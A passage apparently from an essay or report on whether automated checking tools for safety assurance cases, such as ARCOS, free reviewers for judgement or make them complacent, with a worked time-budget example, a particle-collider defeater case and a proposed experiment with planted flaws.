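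Experienced reviewers have seen something similar with diagrams drawn by people. Kelly warned of "the illusion of pictures", in which complex, coloured and hyperlinked diagrams make authors and readers overconfident. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings several yards long and thinks their complexity gives false comfort. He also found that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. Automated checks could encourage this habit, because confirming that every check passed is easier than asking whether they were the right checks.

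These observations do not come from experiments. The ACCESS experiment timed people building assurance cases, but nobody reviewed the cases. The CERN experts reviewed an argument, but had no automated verdicts to consult. Neither study can show whether reviewers become less careful when a tool reports no problems.

DARPA would reply that reviewers with too much evidence are already superficial. Greenwell and colleagues' study partly supports this, because both of its reviewers missed many fallacies without any automation to distract them. If a program checks versions, links and arithmetic, people can spend more time on questions that need judgement.

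Whether the tools make assurance cheaper or more reliable depends on how the saved time is used. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for the cart's case and spends 30 of them confirming that files exist, versions match and calculations are correct. That leaves ten hours to judge whether the hazard log is complete and the evidence is relevant. If a tool does the 30 hours of checking in a few minutes and the manufacturer still pays for 40 hours, the reviewer has about four times as long for these harder questions. If the manufacturer pays for only ten, the review is cheaper but no more thorough. If it pays for five because the tool's results look clean, the reviewer has half as long as before for the harder questions, and the review gets worse.

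If people use the time a tool saves to do better review, that time does not also lower the cost. The case for ARCOS rests heavily on speed, so a fair evaluation would also have to report how many hours people still spent judging the evidence.

Habli and colleagues, like Bloomfield, suggest that automation could remove some of the thinking that makes a case useful. The collider team did some of this thinking in meetings twice a week, where people who had each written about their own subsystem compared their arguments. One branch included the claim that the graphite block and other absorbers would safely absorb a stray beam. This was true only if the beam's particles were not packed too densely, and a different subsystem monitored their density. The team recorded the doubt as a defeater and linked it to that subsystem's branch. A program can preserve such a link and report when it breaks, but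 here people had to talk to each other to discover that it was needed.

Researchers could test both sides of the dispute by planting flaws in a case, some that a tool can detect, such as an outdated file, and some that it cannot, such as a missing hazard. Half the reviewers would receive the tool's results, and all would have the same number of hours. If the reviewers with the tool found more of the missing hazards, automation would have freed their time for judgement, and if they found fewer, it would have made them less careful. Repeating the test with fewer hours for the reviewers with the tool would show how much review time a manufacturer could save before the quality of the review fell.
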